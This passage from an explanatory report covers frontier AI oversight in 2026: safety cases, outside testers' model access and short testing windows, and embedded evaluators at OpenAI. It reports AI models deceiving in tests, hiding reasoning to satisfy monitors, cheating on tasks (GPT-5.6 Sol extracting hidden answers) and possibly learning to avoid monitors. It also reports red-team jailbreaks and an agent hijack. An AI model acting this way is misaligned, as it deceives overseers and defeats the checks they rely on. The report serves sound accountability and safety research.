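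Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists three steps from the essay: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only the other two steps would slow development, and no company can take them alone.

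The letter and the essay ask for coordinated pacing, which differs from the halt clauses of 2023. A company with a halt clause stops when its own model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards, even if no other company stops. With coordinated pacing, companies slow down together, so none has to fall behind. This answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but one unwilling company can keep the others from slowing down.

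Competition law is another obstacle. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He advised against announcing or promising this because of the legal concerns. He thought companies that slow down because a law or lawsuit requires it would not have this problem.

In their request to the court, Florida's lawyers argued that the defendants had said they could not stop unless governments made them, and so "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

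In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, regardless of what its rivals do. The delay is short, which is probably why one company could commit to it alone.

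## Do developers make the safety cases that scientists asked for?

OpenAI restarted training in October 2026 after deciding for itself that its new defences were good enough. The scientists had asked developers to justify such decisions with a safety case, and governments to have that case checked.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once demonstrated safety mainly by following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not prompt companies to examine the safety of a whole system. A safety case has to justify the safety of the whole system, and good test results don't count until someone explains why they are sufficient.

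### How to build a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objective is the level of safety the developer has to show, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster.
- The scope is the setting in which the argument holds, including who can use the system, which safeguards are running and when the argument expires.
- The arguments form a hierarchy of claims. If the claims at the bottom are true, the claim at the top should follow.
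- The evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The developer also explains how it got the evidence.

Readers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The scientists also wanted each claim to be falsifiable, meaning the developer should be able to name a finding that would prove it wrong.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that repairs software, but fears that criminals could use it to attack the power grid. Its top claim might be that if it offers the agent only through its own website for the next six months, the agent will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a blackout affecting a million people. Four sub-claims support this:

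1. *Criminals would need the agent to operate the grid's control equipment for them.* The evidence is a study by grid engineers. The claim is false if criminals have an easier way to cause the blackout.
2. *The agent cannot operate that equipment.* It failed all 50 trials on a replica, with its refusals switched off and experts helping it. The claim is false if anyone gets it to succeed.
3. *The agent did not fail on purpose.* Its scores barely rose when the company trained it on similar tasks. The claim is false if a little training produces a big jump.
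4. *Nobody will make the agent much more capable within six months.* The evidence is how much new tools improved earlier agents, and how well the company protects the weights. The claim is false if a new tool produces a much larger gain, or if thieves get the weights.

The top claim depends on all four. If the engineers missed an easier attack, the agent's poor performance on the replica doesn't matter. The 50 failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that succeeds in 6% of trials would still fail 50 in a row about 5% of the time.

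The problem is worse when the limit is strict. In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No company could establish this by testing alone, because showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in ten million trials would take about 30 million trials without an occurrence. The company would also have to reason about how the harm would happen, and that reasoning can be wrong.

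### Cannot, could not get through, would not try

The power-grid example is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, regardless of its safeguards or how it tends to behave. Most safety frameworks already imply this argument, because a company that finds its model below every threshold treats it as safe to release. The argument fails once tests show that the model can cause the harm.

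If next year's agent can operate the equipment, the company has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attack. It might claim that the agent refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring catches most of what gets past the refusals, and that thieves cannot steal the weights. Much of the evidence comes from people who try to break the safeguards, and the argument is much weaker if one of them succeeds with a method that criminals could also use. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument when it released Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI with Astra.

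If the agent might attack the grid on its own initiative, and hacks well enough to get past its monitors, the company has to argue that it would not try. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a set of claims that could form such an argument. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, is to assess whether:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
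- strong tests fail to bring out subversion;
- the models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The final claim is really about safeguards, and it gives the company something to fall back on if one of the others is false.

### The scientists' standard

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked developers to identify hazards, describe their safeguards, show that their systems would not cross certain red lines, and model possible outcomes. They put the burden of proof on developers partly because they doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test AI systems reliably.

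Governments would set the risk limit, have each safety case assessed, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if a safety claim later proved false. Bengio and colleagues thought people who disagree about how capable AI will become could still accept this arrangement, because the developer of a weak system can easily make its safety case.

A company cannot create that authority by itself, but it can publish its safety case, finish it before making the decision, say what would prove it wrong and let outsiders review it. The table compares company documents on these four points.

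| Document | Published? | Written before the decision? | Could evidence prove it wrong? | Outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability and safeguards reports, 2024–2026 | Summaries | Yes | Partly; tests had no fixed pass mark | Experts gave advice but had no veto |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, from 2025 | Yes, with redactions | No for Opus 4; unclear for Opus 4.6 | Partly; clear scope, but a risk level in words | Yes, by METR |
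| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | Yes, with redactions | Often not; they follow a schedule | Partly; some supporting claims are specific | Yes, of some parts |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases | Apparently not | Yes, before release | Outsiders cannot tell | None required |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Only the guidelines | Yes, before a run starts or continues | Probably; new findings can pause a run | Outsiders began to assess related claims in November |

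### Anthropic: three kinds of report

From October 2024 until February 2026, before Anthropic decided whether to release a model, its staff had to explain in a capability report why the model was far enough below the next threshold. If they could not, they had to show in a safeguards report that the protections met the required standard.

The reports were not full safety cases. Staff argued that a model complied with the policy, but Buhl and colleagues think a safety case must also justify the policy itself and explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough.

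The sabotage risk reports are closer to what the scientists described, because their arguments are directly about harm. In the first, a pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also specified which future models the argument would cover, which helps readers know when it no longer applies. But METR dated its review 28 October, and Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, so the published argument came much too late to inform that release.

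Anthropic was quicker with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR reviewed a version of the sabotage report dated 11 February and then a revised version dated 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

The Risk Reports, which began in the same month, cover several catastrophic risks from all of Anthropic's models. According to Zvi, they are supposed to include threat models, evidence, safeguards and a look back at earlier decisions. They are the fullest safety arguments of the three, but their timing is less useful. Anthropic published the second report on 14 August for a period that ended on 15 July. The reports mostly cover models already in use, though Anthropic has promised separate analyses for significantly more capable models.

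It is also hard to imagine a finding, short of a catastrophe, that would disprove the ratings in these reports. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blogger's reading of the 186-page document, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Some of the more specific claims have been easier to test. For example, Anthropic reported in August that its acceleration was below a factor of two, which gave METR a number it could check and dispute.

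### Google DeepMind: a safety case before release

Google DeepMind promises a document that it calls a safety case. If a model has reached a threshold, the company's internal reviewers must find the safety case adequate before general release, so it comes early enough to affect the release decision.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full safety case from such a review, and its framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve one. The company also promises to update its safety cases but doesn't specify which findings would require an update.

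### OpenAI: a "north star" for training

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, while it was still keeping its most capable models out of training. The guidelines state that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

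The guidelines are more concrete than that phrase suggests. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team explains how its training methods, isolated environments and live monitoring will keep the run safe.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
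3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If a new finding might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

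The last step comes closer to the falsifiable claims scientists asked for than anything in the other companies' documents, because a specific discovery can invalidate the argument and stop the work. The individual vetoes are also valuable, though Zvi would add vetoes for the board and technical staff so that one level of management does not hold them all.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. It restarted training three days later but does not appear to have published a safety case for that decision.

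On 18 November OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to release. It is unclear whether these safety cases meet the company's September ideal or whether it has started to use the term for something less demanding. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, had proposed that companies commit in their frameworks to making safety cases at several stages, and to choosing safeguards according to how much confidence each case deserves. OpenAI has moved towards the first commitment. The second would be easier to check if OpenAI published its safety cases.

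### Is the evidence good enough?

Many of the arguments against relying on safety cases come from the scientists who asked for them. Bengio and colleagues wanted large safety margins because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability, and they warned that advanced models might behave differently when tested.

An inability argument needs tests that the model fails, and Anthropic was running out of them for automated research. According to ai.rud.is, its models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests by August 2026, which left the company less confident in its "low" rating for that risk.

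Arguments that a model would not try to do harm are also weak if the model can hide its reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. This account is second-hand, but it fits with OpenAI's finding that Astra can evade some monitors when told to. If a model can do so without being told to, its written reasoning is poor evidence of what it intends.

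OpenAI's guidelines address the problem in two ways, according to The Indian Express. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so the model doesn't learn to disguise it. Both measures seem sensible, but neither shows how a model that recognised a test would have behaved if it hadn't.

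A developer can also miss a danger altogether. Zvi worries about safety arguments that work through a list of risks. He wants OpenAI to follow its guidelines, but thinks that even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. In the power-grid example, the engineers have to think of every practical way to cause the blackout. That is difficult with human attackers, and probably much harder with an AI system that is better than the engineers at finding attacks.

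Critics in older industries have long complained that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026).

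The main reply is that a developer learns something from writing the argument down, even if the argument isn't good enough yet. Buhl and colleagues describe this as a way to stress-test a risk assessment, since explicit claims make it easier for the developer and outsiders to find the weak ones. Anthropic's first Risk Report supports this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, a gap METR could identify only because Anthropic had written its argument down. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

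Publication also makes it harder to leave out bad news. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts in August that it had no obligation to reveal. His praise depends on the assumption that the company is not leaving out the worst.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran its models without biological-weapons filters in exchanges with contractors for eleven months. The company then downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If it hadn't published that verdict, it might never have made a public correction. But writing the February report did not help Anthropic's staff notice that the filters were off, so someone also has to check that the safeguards described in such a report are running.

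How much this weakness matters depends on what a company does when its safety case is poor. A company that treats the case as permission to proceed needs strong evidence, and nobody has enough for the most capable models. Even an immature method is useful if the company proceeds only when the argument is convincing, because doubt then counts against release. The scientists wanted this second approach, which is why they put the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI's vetoes and Google DeepMind's review before release would both allow it, but neither company appears to have announced that it stopped a model because its safety case failed. Anthropic's current policy does not appear to require a halt when outside reviewers find a Risk Report unconvincing.

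## How much access did outside testers get to models before release?

Developers usually base their safety arguments on tests they ran themselves. Outsiders can run their own tests, but what they find depends on the access the company gives them. The scientists wanted auditors to be able to inspect the model's internals (white-box access) and fine-tune it (train it further) from the start of development. Between 2023 and the summer of 2026, outside testers usually got a nearly finished model for a few days to a few weeks.

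Most of these testers came from METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### A scale of access

With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or changing its code. A clean result is especially weak evidence because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

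*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The table draws on both papers and adds who is known to have had each kind of access.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | Who had it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Harmful answers to prompts that the tester thinks of | All the testers below |
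| A version without refusals | What the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, CAISI |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed a task, held back or cheated | METR, for GPT-5 and later OpenAI models |
| Scores or reasoning from the safety filters | Where the filters are weakest | UK AISI, CAISI |
| Probabilities of each possible next word | How likely a rare harmful answer is | Apparently nobody |
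| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training has hidden | Apparently nobody |
| Activations, gradients and weights | Faults that a search through prompts would probably miss | Apparently nobody |
| Training records, design documents, internal test results | Shortcuts in development and gaps in the company's own tests | UK AISI, CAISI and METR, in part |

Testers can get very different results from a version of a model without refusals. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the released version of GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of cases, averaged over 24 test environments, while a version without the usual safety training did so in 28.36%. The difference suggests how much more often the model might act deceptively if someone undid that training.

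Fine-tuning lets a tester try to undo a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety training. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, so a tester who cannot fine-tune the model may underestimate what a thief could do with it.

Access to a model's activations could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a tester worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Using prompts alone, the tester can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but access to activations also lets them check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart, the model has little to base its flattery on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are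 still imperfect.

Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's visible reasoning, or to a version that doesn't refuse requests, as black-box access, because the tester still sees only what the model writes. By that definition, nearly all the access companies gave in these years was black-box, though some of it was unusually good. Neither the companies nor the testers reported any access to weights, activations or gradients (which show how a small change to the input would alter the answer).

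### Do testers need more than prompts?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access shows how a system would behave in practice, works for any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. This view leaves open when an audit needs more. Prompts may be enough to answer questions such as whether a hiring tool treats women worse than men. They are much less adequate for assessing the dangers that worried the scientists, which include stolen weights and models that behave well only during testing.

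Companies have reasons to limit access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or a way around the safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. A company can let testers run their analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave, or bring them on site, as nuclear plants do with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than outside testers, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

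### Who got in

Outside testing before release predates the scientists' paper. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, and METR published its first evaluation of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023.

Governments later got access too. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American and British institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December and published a technical report, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes.

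In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Secrecy may be necessary for work on weapons, but the announcement included no model names or results from the evaluations, so the public can't tell what CAISI found or whether a company changed anything in response.

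Among the non-profits, METR seems to have had the best access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model's training. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the extra access had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

METR could not check OpenAI's answers, however. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, OpenAI said it had not trained the model in a way that would push it to hide its reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true. An auditor with access to training records could have checked the claim about training.

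### A week or less

Testers need time to adapt their tests to a new model and rerun those that go wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems.

The table gives some of the testing periods that companies or testers have disclosed. Most come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that quotes the companies' own documents. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it. Many companies never disclosed a period, so the ones in the table may not be typical.

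| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; first access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
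| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

Only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to the European figure. There is no sign of improvement after that, even though models were becoming more capable and therefore harder to test.

Short testing periods limited what outside testers could conclude. After six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

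SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio cut back the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. OpenAI had spent most of August strengthening its controls for the model.

Even a longer testing period can be less useful if the model keeps changing. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR says its main results date from after the bug warning, so the most useful part of the two weeks was probably the last few days.

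A month of testing delays a release, and the company may still be changing the model during that month. But a company that wanted more thorough tests could give testers access earlier, as the scientists suggested, and let them develop their methods on unfinished versions. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that testers accept the terms they are given because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

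### What deeper access found

The best evidence for deeper access comes from two companies' work with the government institutes. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

- prototypes of the safeguards, before OpenAI put them into use;
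- versions of the models with some guardrails removed;
- OpenAI's internal rules on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
- the option to switch off some protections, so that it could test the others separately.

The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. These weaknesses included universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of harmful requests, and settings that could let harmful material through without triggering the monitors. OpenAI retrained some of its filters and changed parts of the product.

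UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, it needed sophisticated methods to get past them, and developing those methods set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans. Criminals would not have had this help, so the number of reports overstates what they would have found.

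CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent that seemed harmless because of other protections. When the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, about half of its attempts to take control of the agent's computer succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the system before release but apparently found the flaws after customers had started using it.

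Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI design documents for the classifiers that guard its models, live scores from those classifiers, and model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the system, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The report concludes that deeper access lets government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

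The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include, but both institutes referred readers to them, and NIST described the security improvements as concrete. The accounts support Casper and colleagues' argument, at least for safeguards, because testers found more when they could see how the defences worked. They provide less evidence about whether outsiders could detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The scientists wanted access to the model's internals for that purpose.

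### Models that outsiders tested late or not at all

Companies gave all this access voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when an assessment is appropriate.

Outside testers' access to models was uneven across developers. METR's list of its model evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, records partnerships with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, between March 2023 and September 2026. xAI has also given METR access to its models, but the list includes no evaluations of them. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, because both companies publish the weights of many of their models. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access, but only after it is too late to stop the release.

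xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, so it gave the public no account of any outside tests. It reached an agreement with CAISI about ten months later.

Some testers published their reports long after the models' release. METR's evaluation of GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and METR published its report on the model in April. Such reports can still help other researchers, but customers had already been using both models for weeks.

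Researchers can also test a released product without asking the company. Several speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal protection for researchers who do this, according to Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind added that there were no settled rules about whom researchers should tell when they find a flaw.

### What testers could say, and what they could not find out

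METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far testing before release had come. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's full reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden information about the answers. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) considered neither figure reliable.

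METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report because it had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

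METR takes no payment for this work, but companies let it use their models for free. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and OpenAI had reported them, so the company would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid the monitors. A tester who receives a finished model cannot distinguish such avoidance from real improvement. METR wrote that making this distinction would take "deep access to internal systems", which companies began to offer only in the autumn of 2026, when they agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies.

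## What can the evaluators now working inside companies see and publish?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as its own employees. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Both promises concern embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation but spend weeks or months inside the company using its internal systems.

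Unlike testers of the finished model, evaluators inside a company might be able to tell whether a model that stops misbehaving has improved or has learned to avoid the monitors. Suppose a model begins to fake its test results in the third week of training. Its developer penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it, and by the sixth week the monitor catches nothing. An evaluator inside the company could compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), read what each version did, and look up how the developer responded to the first warnings. Apollo Research calls this kind of study a training-run assessment and wants third parties to conduct such assessments routinely.

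### What evaluators asked for

A company's employees don't all see the same things, so "employee-like access" could mean very little or a great deal. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, tried to pin it down within a week. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, who set five conditions:

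- Evaluators should be independent. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company would have a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, customers' data and public safety.
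- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators' access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should include private conversations with staff.

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, both of whom had earlier called for outside audits of frontier models. So did the chief executive of Transluce, a research lab that two months later accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of several of these conditions. (All the signatories signed in a personal capacity.)

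Three days after the letter, researchers at GovAI and elsewhere published a more detailed design, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends that evaluators start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models are aligned. The researchers wanted the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent findings. They also argued that embedding can be more secure than other ways of giving evaluators deep access.

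In October, METR proposed a way to assess how badly a developer's AI agents might plausibly behave. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal's standard for access as "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the code the company uses to train its models.

### Trial runs before the promises

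Companies had already tried versions of this. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

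The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since patched all the ones that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The results describe the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. In October, the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Keeping the full report private is reasonable because a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it. The evaluators also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, which is harder to defend. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

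METR had better terms for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, at least on redactions. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluators could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Lack of time was the bigger problem in that investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the company first allowed them two days and later invited them back twice. The three had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident, or lacked key details.

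### Three dismissals

In the week of 28 September, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed the three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company's research leaders replied the next day. They described a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints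 the reply in full.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that nobody specified what he had said or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

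Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter describes him as taking care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a real rule on confidential information and also be a critic whom managers are glad to lose.

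Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably make an embedded evaluator's job harder, because OpenAI employees now have a motive to say less when an evaluator asks an awkward question. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would not fully solve this, because they protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them.

The three researchers had asked OpenAI to keep working with third parties, and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which turned out to include METR.

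### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

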